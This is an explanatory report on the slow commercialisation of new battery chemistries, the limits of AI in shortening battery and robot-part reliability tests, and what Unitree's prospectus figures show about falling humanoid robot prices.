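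The short cycle also applies only to prototypes. A 3D printer can make a different leg every day, but a factory that uses die-casting and moulding needs new tools when the shape changes, and the new leg still has to pass durability tests. AI can help a company choose a better design before it pays for those tools, but frequent redesigns after that are expensive, however quickly a computer can produce them.

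## Why do new battery chemistries take decades to reach mass production?

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, 11 years after researchers reported their cobalt oxide cathode. Other chemistries have taken from about five years to more than forty to reach their first customers, depending partly on which laboratory result counts as the start. Weak demand explains some of the longest waits. But solid-state cells have had rich backers and eager customers for years, and companies still struggle to make large ones reliably. Even companies that knew what they wanted to build have needed, or expect to need, about five years to get it into production.

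### Five chemistries and their delays

| Chemistry | First laboratory result | First sale | Mass use | Years to first sale | Years to mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion, cobalt oxide cathode | 1980 | 1991 | Mid-1990s | 11 | About 15 |
| Lithium iron phosphate cathode | 1997 | Between 2002 and 2006 | About 2020, in ordinary cars | 5–9 | About 23 |
| Anode made mostly of silicon | Mid-1970s | About 2018 | Not yet | Over 40 | – |
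| Sodium-ion | About 1980 | About 2023 | 2026, if plans hold | Over 40 | About 46 |
| Sulphide solid electrolyte | 1981 | 2023, in tiny cells for industrial equipment | About 2030, if plans hold | 42 | About 49 |

The laboratory dates are the publication dates of early scientific papers. Several sales dates are approximate because the first products sold in small numbers. The 2026 date for sodium-ion comes from CATL, the Chinese company that makes the most electric-car batteries. It announced in April that mass production would start later in the year, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL plans to commence mass production of sodium-ion batteries in 2026*.

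A different start date can change these lags by decades. Silicon's lag to first sale shrinks from over 40 years to about ten when counted from 2008, when researchers showed that silicon nanowires could swell without shattering. Cobalt oxide's lag grows by about four years when counted from the first working rechargeable lithium battery, which Stanley Whittingham built at the oil company Exxon in the 1970s.

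Sulphide electrolytes have at least four plausible start dates. The first sulphide glasses that conduct lithium well date from 1981. Toyota says its partner Idemitsu, a Japanese oil company, began working on solid-state batteries in 2001 and Toyota itself began in 2006. In 2011 researchers found a sulphide that conducts about as well as a liquid electrolyte. If mass use begins in 2030, the lag from these dates will be 49, 29, 24 or 19 years.

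The fairest starting point is probably the first result that resembles the eventual product. From that point, most of these chemistries took roughly 5 to 20 years to reach a first sale. "Decades" describes the time to mass use well, but it often overstates the time to a first product.

### Why a good electrolyte isn't yet a battery

LGPS, a solid sulphide electrolyte reported in 2011, has a conductivity of 1.2 siemens per metre at room temperature, compared with about 1 for many liquid electrolytes. Muy and colleagues report that a newer compound reaches 4.2. Conductivity has therefore not been the main obstacle to solid-state batteries, which would otherwise have arrived years ago.

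LGPS also reacts with both electrodes, and the reaction products degrade the cell over time. A solid electrolyte carries ions only where its particles touch, whereas a liquid one soaks into every pore of the cathode. As the cell charges and discharges, a lithium-metal anode grows and shrinks by 15 to 30% and the cathode by 1 to 5%, so particles pull apart or crack.

Scientific American's *Solid-state batteries have reached a make-or-break moment* describes how tiny voids can destroy a solid-state cell. Lithium leaves these voids when it moves away from the boundary between the anode and the electrolyte. Ions then detour around the voids and pile up elsewhere. Although lithium metal is soft, it can force its way through the hard ceramic electrolyte and short-circuit the cell. Squeezing the cell keeps the layers in contact, but too much pressure cracks the electrolyte or pushes lithium through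 it.

QuantumScape, the American developer whose sample cell was mentioned earlier, has worked on these problems for 15 years and accumulated a deficit of more than $3.9 billion, although that can include accounting losses as well as research spending. The company developed a ceramic that is stable next to lithium using density functional theory, the same kind of calculation used to screen AI-proposed crystals. Co-founder Tim Holme says that making the simulated material in large quantities and at high quality was the bigger challenge.

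The ceramic is brittle and needs baking. QuantumScape eventually found a heat treatment, Cobra, that takes minutes instead of hours. "We got lucky," Holme says, because a fast process might not have produced good material.

Factorial, a Massachusetts company, chose a polymer, which is easier to manufacture but conducts less well than ceramics or sulphides. The company should be able to make its cells with about 80% of existing lithium-ion equipment. A Mercedes with Factorial's cells drove about 1,205 kilometres without stopping in 2025, and the carmaker Stellantis began road tests in June 2026.

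Donut Lab's announcement has fared worse. In January 2026 the Finnish start-up presented what it called the first production-ready solid-state battery. *Investigating The Science Claims Behind The Donut Solid State Battery* (Hackaday, 2026) lists claims of 400 Wh/kg, a full charge in under ten minutes and 100,000 cycles. Testing 100,000 cycles directly would take almost four years, even at ten minutes per charge and ten per discharge. The company raised $25 million and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion, but third-party tests indicated that the battery uses lithium-ion chemistry, according to *Startup's 'miracle' solid-state battery actually uses lithium-ion chemistry, according to third-party tests* (Tyson, 2026).

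Phonandroid's *Présentée comme une prouesse, cette batterie n’était qu’une simple cellule lithium-ion* reports that in June a battery researcher and outside experts presented evidence that the cell was lithium-ion with liquid inside. It settled at about 3.7 volts when half charged, which fits a nickel-rich lithium cathode, and it swelled during charging as a graphite anode does. Its specific energy was about 298 Wh/kg. Finnish authorities were already examining the case by June. An announcement is weak evidence of a new chemistry, even when a product is on display.

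### The dates makers give

CATL plans to produce solid-state batteries on a small scale in 2027, and UA.News' *CATL plans small-scale production of solid-state batteries in 2027* also gives dates for BYD, its main Chinese rival. The Korean company Samsung SDI plans to start mass production of all-solid-state batteries the same year (Gasgoo, *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027*, 2026). Toyota discussed its solid-state battery technology in November 2026 (Báo Mới, *Toyota hé lộ công nghệ pin thể rắn*).

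| Maker | First step | Larger volumes |
|---|---|---|
| CATL | Small-scale production in 2027 | About 2030 |
| BYD | Limited batches in 2027 | By 2030 |
| Samsung SDI | – | "Mass production" from the second half of 2027 |
| Toyota | First car before the end of 2028 | – |

Toyota's record suggests adding a few years to its target dates. It first promised solid-state cars by 2020, then by 2023, then 2026, and then 2027–28, according to EVXL's *Toyota Promises 40-Year Solid-State EV Batteries By 2028* (2025). *Toyota Aktie*, on a German investors' website, reports that the company now mentions only 2028.

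CATL is more pessimistic. In April 2024 its scientist Wu Kai put solid-state batteries at level 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means ready for mass production, and aimed for level 7 or 8 by 2027. electrive's *CATL rechnet für 2027 mit eigenen Feststoff-Akkus in Kleinserie* (2024) adds that nearly 1,000 people were working on solid-state cells and other new batteries. In June 2026 chairman Zeng Yuqun still put the technology at level 4, according to Caixin's *Solid-State Battery Tech Far From Mass Production, CATL Chairman Says* (2026). With only nine levels, though, a technology can progress a lot without moving up one.

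CATL has also been slow to increase the size of its solid-state cells. According to SMM's *CATL's Solid-State Battery Layout*, 20 amp-hour cells entered trial production in November 2024, and in 2026 the company was still preparing for cells above 60 amp-hours. Gasgoo's *Robin Zeng on All-Solid-State Batteries* reports that Zeng considers the chance of solid-state cells in a million vehicles before 2030 "very small". CATL makes its money from liquid-electrolyte cells, so it has a reason to play down a replacement, while Toyota and Samsung SDI have a reason to promote their solid-state cells. A first, expensive car in 2027 or 2028 and large volumes after 2030 would fit both accounts.

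### From one good cell to a hundred thousand a day

Some faults hardly ever show up in small cells. The separator is the thin layer that keeps the electrodes apart, and in a solid-state cell the electrolyte does that job. If flaws are scattered at random, the share of cells with at least one is:

share = 1 − e^(−flaws per square metre × area)

Suppose a battery separator has one dangerous flaw in every 10 square metres. A laboratory coin cell uses about 1.5 square centimetres of separator, so about one in 67,000 coin cells would have a flaw. A 20 amp-hour cell might need half a square metre, and about 5% of those cells would have a flaw. A robot pack with 32 such cells would have an 80% chance of containing at least one flawed cell. A laboratory could therefore test thousands of coin cells without finding the flaw that would make the pack unsellable.

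The factory then has to coat kilometres of foil evenly with the same recipe. A machine that coats 50 metres a minute covers 3 kilometres an hour, and if the thickness drifts unnoticed for an hour, all of that foil may be scrap. CATL usually monitors each line with over 3,000 sensors, according to Scientific American. Halle Cheeseman, who used to fund battery research at the American agency ARPA-E, doubts that American makers would know where to put even a tenth as many.

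Losses also multiply from step to step. If each of ten steps spoils 3% of the product, 74% of the cells come out good. If each spoils 10%, only 35% do, and the maker has still paid for the materials in the cells it throws away. To raise this share, called the yield, the maker has to find out which step caused each failure. Output must then rise at least a hundredfold, because a pilot line makes only about 1,000 cells a day and a car-battery factory has to make at least 100,000. At least 14 Western battery start-ups have failed since January 2025 while trying to scale up.

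A new chemistry may also need a raw material that nobody sells in bulk. Sulphide electrolytes are made from lithium sulphide, which previously had little industrial use. Idemitsu ran two small demonstration plants before committing to a larger pilot plant, which should make several hundred tonnes of electrolyte a year from 2027, according to electrive's *Toyota-Partner Idemitsu Kosan baut Pilotanlage für Festelektrolyten* (2026). A separate lithium sulphide plant is due the same year. Suppliers hesitate to build plants until a carmaker commits, which carmakers hesitate to do until they can buy the material. *Toyota Aktie* attributes Toyota's late date more to building these plants than to laboratory work.

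Carmakers approve a new cell in stages, although the details vary. An A-sample shows that the design works. A B-sample is close to the final design and goes into test vehicles. A C-sample is made with production tools, and a D-sample comes from the finished production process for final approval. Each stage needs its own tests, and a major design change can send the cell back a stage. QuantumScape shipped its first A-samples at the end of 2022 and its first B-samples made with the Cobra process in autumn 2025 (South, 2025, *QuantumScape Live*).

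### Northvolt, which had no new chemistry to invent

The Swedish company Northvolt shows how much can go wrong after the science is finished. Former Tesla executives founded it in 2016 to make conventional lithium-ion cells in Europe. It chose a site in the northern town of Skellefteå in 2017, assembled its first cell there in December 2021 and began deliveries in 2022.

Northvolt planned to produce 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year in the factory's first phase, but made less than 1 in 2023. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024. Northvolt had raised about $15 billion in investment, loans and public support by the time it filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

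Money clearly wasn't enough for Northvolt. The company also started projects in several countries at once and tried to make its own cathode material, so its failure was partly one of management. But Asian companies mass-produce very similar cells, which suggests that Northvolt mainly lacked know-how. AI software that could diagnose a faulty production line might replace some of the experience a new company lacks. It would first need data from the line, though, and much of the best data belongs to companies like CATL.

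### Which years could AI or money have saved?

QuantumScape's history divides roughly into three periods.

| Period | What came at the end | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2022 | First A-samples | Intelligence, to find a stable ceramic and explain the short circuits |
| 2022–2025 | B-samples made with the faster baking process | Intelligence to find the process, and money for more trial furnaces |
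| 2025–2028 | Planned start of a commercial line | Money, to order machines early and build in parallel |

As an illustration, if better ideas had halved the first 12 years and cut one year from the remaining six, the whole path would have taken 11 years instead of 18. But the researchers still had to build and cycle cells to learn which ideas were right, so even a perfect theorist might not have halved the first 12 years.

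AI tools for scientists are mostly built for the early years of development. Berkeley Lab is leading FORUM-AI, a four-year, $10 million project to help researchers with work from forming hypotheses to running laboratory experiments. It is meant to shorten the kind of research that took decades for lithium-ion batteries, but it does not cover manufacturing. Ouyang Minggao, a battery scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicted in January 2024 that AI would greatly accelerate solid-state battery research, but he expected the chance of an industrial breakthrough to improve only around 2030.

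A company with enough money can run several pilot lines at once, or build a factory before the cell has passed its tests. Building early is risky because a late change to the cell could make the machines useless. Neither money nor intelligence can do much to shorten the ageing tests on cells, the minimum time needed to build and commission a factory, or a carmaker's schedule for new models.

Three cases suggest that it takes roughly five years to get from a settled design to production. Toyota announced a "breakthrough" in durability in 2023, while it was still developing a method for mass production, and now expects the first car with the battery by the end of 2028. QuantumScape's path from A-samples to a commercial line should take five to six years. Northvolt needed about five years from site to first deliveries, even with a chemistry it could copy. The Toyota and QuantumScape dates are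 plans, which tend to slip in this industry.

### Were companies just not trying?

Perhaps past delays were long because few people wanted the product and nobody paid to develop it. Lithium iron phosphate fits this explanation well. It reached customers within a decade, but a large market in ordinary cars took about 15 more years to develop, partly because few electric cars existed and their makers wanted more range than these batteries offered.

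Sodium-ion is a better test, because a single large company changed its prospects. Researchers had known the basic chemistry since about 1980, but lithium cells stored more energy for their weight, so most companies ignored sodium. CATL presented its first sodium-ion cell in July 2021 and planned to have a basic supply chain by 2023. High lithium prices in 2022 made a substitute more attractive. If mass production starts in 2026 as planned, CATL will have gone from presenting its first cell to mass production in about five years, after four decades in which the chemistry made little progress.

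The reply is largely right about sodium, and a forecast for the next chemistry based on sodium's 46-year lag would be far too pessimistic. But sodium-ion was an easy case because it uses a liquid electrolyte and can be made with much of the same equipment as lithium-ion, so CATL could reuse what it already knew. CATL also probably worked on the cells for some time before showing them, so the true figure is probably more than five years.

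Weak demand can't explain why solid-state cells have taken so long, because they have had the commitment that sodium lacked. Toyota has worked on them for 20 years and CATL for more than a decade. The Chinese government brought rival manufacturers together in a consortium in 2024. Under its latest plan, described in *Полностью твердотельные батареи CATL могут появиться уже в 2027 году* (2026), large-scale use would still be only in its initial stage by 2030.

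### Robots don't have to wait for cars

These dates are mostly for cars, which need much larger batteries than robots. QuantumScape plans a line that will make 100 megawatt-hours of batteries a year from 2028, aimed at data centres, aerospace and defence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is QS Stock Surging Over 8% Overnight?*. That would be enough for only about 1,300 electric cars with 75 kilowatt-hour packs, or about 43,000 humanoids with packs the size of Figure's, which is more than three times the yearly output Figure hopes for from its first production line.

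Robots can also use smaller cells. At 3.6 volts, 32 of CATL's 20 amp-hour cells would store 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so a robot maker wouldn't have to wait for the cells above 60 amp-hours that CATL is preparing. Small production runs would also need less electrolyte. If a kilowatt-hour of cells takes 1 kg of sulphide, which is only a rough guess, 300 tonnes from a pilot plant would be enough for about 130,000 robots.

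A robot company could therefore get solid-state cells a few years before they are common in cars, if it is willing to pay more. Cheeseman estimates that early solid-state cells cost two to three times as much as cells with liquid electrolytes. But small buyers rarely persuade a chemical company to build a plant, so robot companies would still depend on car, drone or data-centre customers to pay for the factories.

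## Which tests can AI shorten, and which must run their course?

AI can shorten battery cycle tests the most, because data from a cell's first 50 to 100 charges can help predict how long it will last. In one study, software predicted cycle life from 50 cycles with an average error of about 7%. AI helps much less with tests for ageing in storage or rare fires, and with tests that a regulator or customer requires in full.

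### Faster and hotter tests

A battery test of 1,000 cycles takes 250 days if each charge and each discharge lasts three hours, and 83 days if each lasts one hour. But a faster test can cause damage that wouldn't occur in a robot, or fail to reveal damage that would.

Fast charging can push lithium ions into the anode faster than the graphite absorbs them, so some turn into metal on its surface and the cell wears out early. Faster discharging sometimes has the opposite effect, so a fast test can make a battery look better than it is. *"Knees" in lithium-ion battery aging trajectories* (Attia, Bills and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which doubling the discharge rate from 1C to 2C eliminated a sudden late drop in capacity. Part of the reason may be that each cycle took less time, so the cells had aged for fewer days by the same cycle count.

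For calendar ageing, engineers store cells in a hot chamber and convert the result with the Arrhenius relation, which describes how heat speeds up a chemical reaction:

speed-up = e^[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

E is the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and T₁ and T₂ are the cool and hot temperatures in kelvin. Suppose the barrier is 0.5 electronvolts and the cells are kept at 60 °C instead of 24 °C. The reaction then runs 8.2 times as fast, so six months at 60 °C are equivalent to about four years at 24 °C. They would be equivalent to only 2.7 years if the barrier were 0.4 electronvolts, and to 6.3 years if it were 0.6.

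The conversion also assumes that one reaction dominates at every temperature. In *A decade of insights*, Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this on 232 commercial cells of eight types, some stored for 13 years. For one Panasonic cell, the results at 45 and 60 °C predicted that it would lose a tenth of its capacity in 128 weeks at 24 °C, but it took 231 weeks. The predictions were also wrong for most of the other cells the team checked this way.

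Extrapolating from early results at room temperature also works poorly. Lam and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each cell's first measurements and extended it. They needed almost five years of data, or about 90% of the time the cells took to reach the limit, to predict the lifetime of 90% of the cells to within six months.

How fast a stored battery ages depends on its charge as well as its temperature. In a simulation of 12 months' storage, *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) found that a fully charged cell at 10 °C lost more capacity than a cell at 40 °C with 30% charge. A spare robot battery kept fully charged at a swapping station may therefore age faster than one stored half charged, and a test at a different charge level from the one used in storage would miss this.

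### Reading a battery's future in its first cycles

Early in a battery cell's life, its capacity is a poor predictor of how long it will last. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) cycled 124 lithium iron phosphate cells of one commercial model, using 72 fast-charging schedules. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles before falling to 80% of their rated capacity. Yet at cycle 100, 81% of them held slightly more charge than at the start.

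The researchers looked instead at how the voltage falls as a cell discharges. They compared the curves from cycles 10 and 100 and measured how much the difference between them varied across the voltage range. This measure alone predicted cycle life with an average error of about 15% in one group of cells and 11% in another that the team tested after building the model. Guessing the average lifetime for every cell would have given errors of 30 to 36%.

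Severson and colleagues suggest a physical reason. The anode in these cells starts larger than needed, so it can lose material without the cell losing capacity, although the voltage curve shifts. Eventually the anode becomes too small to hold all the remaining lithium. Lithium metal then builds up on its surface, and the capacity drops quickly.

Attia (2021) reports that adding more measurements cut the error to about 9%, and that 100 cycles were about 12% of the average lifetime. But the model first had to be trained on 41 cells that had run to failure. A laboratory with a new kind of cell would have to finish such tests before it could shorten later ones.

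In 2020, Attia and others combined early prediction with Bayesian optimisation to find fast-charging schedules that wear cells out slowly. Stanford says the search covered 224 schedules in 16 days instead of 560 days, testing 48 cells at once. Early prediction probably accounts for most of the time saved. If the 100 fast cycles needed for a prediction take about four days, the laboratory could have used early prediction alone to try every schedule once, in five batches, in about 20 days.

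Bayesian methods help more when there are too many conditions to test. *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a Berkeley Lab method that picks the tests where its model is least certain. This reduces the number of tests but not the time each one takes. The method needed 48 experiments to predict how much energy a battery would have left as it aged, with an error below 6%. The study tested one temperature at a time and did not fully account for how a battery's earlier use affects its later ageing.

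### How Discovery Learning works

The most ambitious attempt so far avoids running any of the new cells to failure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, which *Nature* published in February 2026, divide the work between three programs called the learner, the interpreter and the oracle:

1. The learner chooses which cells to test, aiming for a wide range of temperatures and charging speeds.
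2. Engineers build those cells and cycle them 50 times.
3. The interpreter fits a physical model of a battery to the measurements. It estimates 14 properties, such as how fast lithium moves through each electrode, and how they change over the 50 cycles.
4. The oracle predicts each cell's lifetime from these properties. It has learned the connection from older batteries that other laboratories ran to failure.
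5. The learner uses the predictions as if they were test results. It requests more tests where it is unsure, then estimates lifetimes for the cells nobody tested.

The battery company Farasis Energy funded the study and supplied results from 123 large pouch cells of eight types, some with silicon in the anode. The oracle's training data came from public tests of small cylindrical cells with less than a twentieth of the pouch cells' capacity. The researchers sorted the Farasis cells into 37 groups, each with one cell type and one set of test conditions. The learner chose 26 of these groups, which contained 63 cells.

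The average error over all 37 groups was 7.2%. It was almost the same for the 26 groups with early data (7.1%) as for the 11 without (7.4%), but the groups without early data had some larger errors. Their root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 142 cycles, compared with 56 for the groups with early data.

University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* describes the last step as a prediction for prototypes that nobody has built. But the learner chose its tests within each cell type and estimated the remaining groups only from temperature and charging and discharging speeds, so the 11 untested groups were probably familiar cell types under new conditions, not new designs.

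Zhang and colleagues also count a cell as worn out when it falls to 90% of its original capacity. A robot maker that keeps using its batteries until they fall to 80% would need to predict further ahead.

### Four years or twelve weeks?

Zhang and colleagues claim savings of 98% in time and 95% in energy. Their calculation that the time falls from 1,333 days to 33 is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that the laboratory can test only eight cells at once.

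Testing 123 cells eight at a time takes 16 rounds of 83.3 days each, or 1,333 days. The learner needs only 63 cells tested for 50 cycles each, which takes eight rounds of 4.2 days, or 33 days. The fortyfold saving comes from making each round twenty times shorter and halving the number of rounds.

| Laboratory | 1,000 cycles for every cell | 50 cycles | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cells at a time | 1,333 days | 33 days for 63 cells | 98% |
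| All 123 cells at once | 83 days | 4 days for 123 cells | 95% |

A battery company with 123 free channels would save 79 days rather than three and a half years. It also wouldn't need the learner, which can't start its second round of tests until the first is finished. Testing all the cells at once for 50 cycles would take four days and lower the average error to 6.4%.

The energy estimate depends on the same assumptions, because most of the 8.5 megawatt-hours in the conventional case goes to running the test equipment for 1,333 days. Making fewer cells saves only about 0.26 megawatt-hours.

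Seventy-nine days is still a large saving if a team has to repeat the test, because four redesigns tested one after another would finish about ten months sooner. The forecasts are accurate enough to drop a design that would last 500 cycles when the target is 1,000. But their average error is 7%, so a forecast of 1,030 cycles doesn't show that a battery will reach 1,000, and the most promising designs still need the full test.

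### New chemistries and sudden failures

Discovery Learning passed one difficult test of whether old data can predict the lifetimes of new batteries. Most of the public cells lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the Farasis cells lost it faster towards the end. The oracle still predicted the Farasis cells' lifetimes well. The Michigan team argues that next-generation lithium-ion batteries share enough physics with older ones for the approach to keep working.

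That argument is weaker for solid-state and lithium-sulphur cells. The oracle was trained on cells with liquid electrolytes, so its training data include no examples of lithium piercing a solid electrolyte or of particles losing contact with one. Lam and colleagues found that even two Panasonic cells with similar chemistry responded differently to temperature in every condition they compared.

Sudden capacity loss is hard to predict from capacity alone. Attia and colleagues illustrate it with a simple formula:

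capacity (%) = 100 − e^(cycles ÷ 150)

This imaginary cell loses less than one percentage point of its capacity in its first 100 cycles. If that early loss continued in a straight line, the cell would fall to 80% at about 2,000 cycles, but under the formula it reaches that level at 449.

Voltage curves can give earlier warning of some failures, as they did for Severson and colleagues, but not all. Attia and colleagues list six causes of sudden capacity loss, some of which leave no electrical sign beforehand. For example, a protective electrolyte additive can run down while the cell works normally, and capacity collapses once the additive is gone. Fifty cycles of electrical data might miss this shortage, which chemical analysis of opened cells could reveal.

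Attia and colleagues also describe experiments on batches of 24 and 48 supposedly identical cells in which the sudden drop came at widely varying times. Robot makers care about the weakest cell as well as the average, because one bad cell can disable a pack whose cells are connected in series.

### Why rare fires need so many cells

If a share p of cells has a dangerous fault, the chance that n randomly chosen cells all pass a test that would reveal it is (1 − p)^n. Engineers often look for the highest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

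(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After 300 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, that limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. If all 123 of Zhang and colleagues' cells passed, that would only rule out fault rates above about 2.4%.

A 1% fire rate would be disastrous for robots. A fleet of 100,000 robots with 13 cells each, as in the Unitree G1, contains 1.3 million cells. Even if one in 100,000 caught fire, there would be 13 fires. To show the rate is lower than that, a company would have to test about 300,000 cells without a fire.

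Cycle-life predictors don't help here because they learn from ordinary wear, while a fire may start with a metal particle that got into one cell at the factory. AI could help inspectors find such particles in X-ray images, but the company would still need many samples to measure how often the inspection misses one.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by assuming that a cell will eventually fail, as Figure did with its pack. They heat or pierce one cell and check whether the fire spreads, a test that takes hours. This approach doesn't show how often cells fail, but it makes each failure less dangerous.

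### Gears, bearings and falls

Bearing makers usually quote the life that 90% of their bearings should reach. For ball bearings, the standard formula is:

life in millions of turns = (C ÷ P)³

P is the load on the bearing, and C is the load at which 90% of bearings survive a million turns. Doubling the load cuts the life to an eighth, so a 10,000-hour test would take 1,250 hours, or 52 days. But too much load can dent the surfaces or squeeze out the lubricant. Grease also deteriorates with time and heat, and a heavier load doesn't reproduce years of aging.

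A 90% survival rate for each bearing means a much lower rate for a whole robot. Suppose each of a humanoid's 31 actuators has one main bearing with a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 hours. If failures are independent, the chance that all 31 last that long is 0.9³¹, or about 4%. Many joints carry less than their rated load, so real robots should do better, but joint makers still need far more than 90% reliability from each bearing.

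To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its gearboxes last 10,000 hours, a company has to run 29 of them that long without a failure. Even if it runs them all at once, the test takes about 14 months.

Metal fatigue tests are easier to speed up. A leg that takes one step a second needs 116 days to take 10 million steps. A machine that bends a metal bracket 50 times a second reaches 10 million bends in just over two days. Plastic parts can't always be tested that fast, because rapid bending heats and softens them. Corrosion also takes time, however fast the part moves.

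Drop and dust tests are already short. A fall takes less than a second, and a standard dust-chamber test lasts at most eight hours. Simulation can still save weeks by predicting whether a casing will crack before anyone has to make one.

Early prediction might work for gears too. Software could track vibration, motor current and the play in a joint, and learn which changes come before a failure. It would need records from many gears that ran until they broke, and humanoid makers have few such records so far. They could start with data from factory robot arms, though bolted-down arms aren't subjected to the shocks of walking and falling.

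### Tests that rules and customers require

A new lithium battery design normally has to pass a series of United Nations transport tests, known as UN 38.3, before a company can ship it. The tests include low air pressure, vibration, shocks, short circuits and overcharging. In the temperature test, batteries spend at least six hours at 72 °C and then at least six at −40 °C, and repeating this ten times takes at least five days. After the overcharge test, the laboratory has to wait seven days to see whether the battery catches fire.

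AI can save a company from repeating the test series by warning that a design is likely to fail, but a forecast can't replace the tests. Companies can ship prototypes for testing, and production runs of up to 100 batteries, without the full series if they pack them more carefully, so shipping rules needn't delay a first trial of a new battery.

Rules for walking robots are less developed. A common safety measure for an industrial robot is to cut its power when someone gets too close, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on that person. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025, but it wasn't written for machines that have to balance. The same year, the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, which is meant for such machines. Standards like this typically take about three years, so a finished version might not arrive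 until 2028.

AI could simulate millions of falls to help the committee choose limits. The members still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and test laboratories then have to learn the new procedures. Until then, a maker can keep people away from its robots or agree on safety measures with each customer.

| Test | Time | What sets the time | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 battery cycles | 83–250 days | Charging speed, and the number of cycles the customer wants | Reject weak designs after 50–100 cycles |
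| Battery ageing in storage | Years | Slow chemical reactions | Improve estimates from hot storage |
| Rare battery fires | Often short, but with a huge number of samples | Statistics | Help find faulty cells |
| 10,000 hours of gear wear | 14 months, or less under heavier loads | Friction, fatigue and ageing grease | Look for early signs of failure |
| Battery transport tests | Weeks | International rules | Predict which designs will fail |
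| Safety approval for walking robots | Not yet settled | Committees, regulators and customers | Simulate falls |

Governments and customers can change the test times they set, and some may skip tests when they need robots urgently. A customer could accept a battery based on an early forecast of its lifespan if the maker promised to replace any pack that wore out too soon.

The maker could then sell robots while the full test continued. At two hours per cycle, a laboratory completes 12 cycles a day. If robots charge once a day, the test cells will soon be years ahead of them and can reveal a problem before customers notice it. The laboratory would have no such lead over Agility's Digit 5, which would plug in about 14 times a day. A laboratory at room temperature also gains no lead on calendar ageing, because cells must be stored for a year to show a year's ageing.

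## Have robots become cheaper through new materials or through production at scale?

Neither new materials nor production at scale explains most of the fall in robot prices so far. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, fell by 72% between 2023 and the first nine months of 2025, but the average cost of making one fell by only about 15%. Unitree first sold five large robots at a huge profit, then thousands of mostly smaller ones at a lower profit on each. Larger volumes and in-house parts cut costs, but new materials played no visible part. For lithium-ion batteries, by contrast, research on chemistry and materials accounts for about half of the fall in cost.

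### What a learning rate can't explain

Forecasts of cheap robots often rely on a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

At a learning rate of 20%, a $10,000 robot costs $8,000 after one doubling and $6,400 after two. After ten doublings it costs about $1,070, or 11% of the original.

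Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies about 18,000 worldwide. AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and had 43.1% of the market, which implies another 22,500 worldwide in those six months. Starting from about 40,000 robots, the next doubling would take less than a year at the 2026 pace. The tenth doubling alone would require more than 20 million additional robots.

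The formula relates cost to output but doesn't explain why costs fall. While output grows, factories get bigger, suppliers compete, engineers simplify designs and researchers find better materials, and the curve doesn't separate their effects. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) write in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* that such models treat technologies as "black boxes". Lower costs can also increase output, because cheaper products sell more. A learning rate therefore can't show how much faster costs would fall if AI improved the research but production stayed the same.

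### Five very profitable robots

Unitree published its prices and costs because it was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai. The table uses figures from the company's draft prospectus of March 2026. The average cost is the total reported cost of the humanoids divided by the number sold.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price | 593,400 yuan | 260,700 yuan | 167,600 yuan |
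| Average cost | 73,200 yuan | 82,300 yuan | 62,200 yuan |
| Gross margin | 88% | 68% | 63% |

At 6.77 yuan to the dollar, the average cost fell from about $10,800 to $9,200. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making the product. (郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, gives slightly different later figures of 69% for 2024 and 63% for the whole of 2025.)

Between 2023 and 2025 the average price fell by 425,800 yuan and the average cost fell by 11,000 yuan. Lower costs therefore account for less than 3% of the price cut, and the rest came from a lower profit on each robot.

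All five humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 were H1s, its full-size model, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Few companies sold humanoids at the time, so Unitree could charge a lot, and it warns in its draft prospectus that these sales aren't comparable with later ones. The smaller G1, which is cheaper to make, came out in May 2024 and soon became the best-selling model. In 2025 Unitree also cut prices to strengthen its position in the market.

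The fairer comparison is between 2024 and 2025, when the average price fell by 93,100 yuan and the average cost by 20,100 yuan, so lower costs account for about 22% of the price cut. Part of the fall in cost still comes from selling a larger share of small robots, and the averages don't show how much comes from that and how much from cheaper production.

The learning rate depends on whether it is calculated from price or cost, and on the start date. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales doubled 9.6 times between the end of 2023 and September 2025. Over that period, the learning rate was about 12% based on price and less than 2% based on cost. If the calculation starts in 2024 instead, the rate based on cost is about 8%. A forecaster who used the 12% rate would mistake a fall in profits, which can't continue forever, for cheaper production.

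Unitree's margin on humanoids fell even though the whole company's gross margin rose from 44% to almost 60%. The company's margin rose partly because its four-legged robots became more profitable and partly because humanoids, which have a higher margin, grew from 2% of its sales to 52%. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, uses the company-wide margin to argue that Unitree must have a real cost advantage, because that margin rose while humanoid prices fell.

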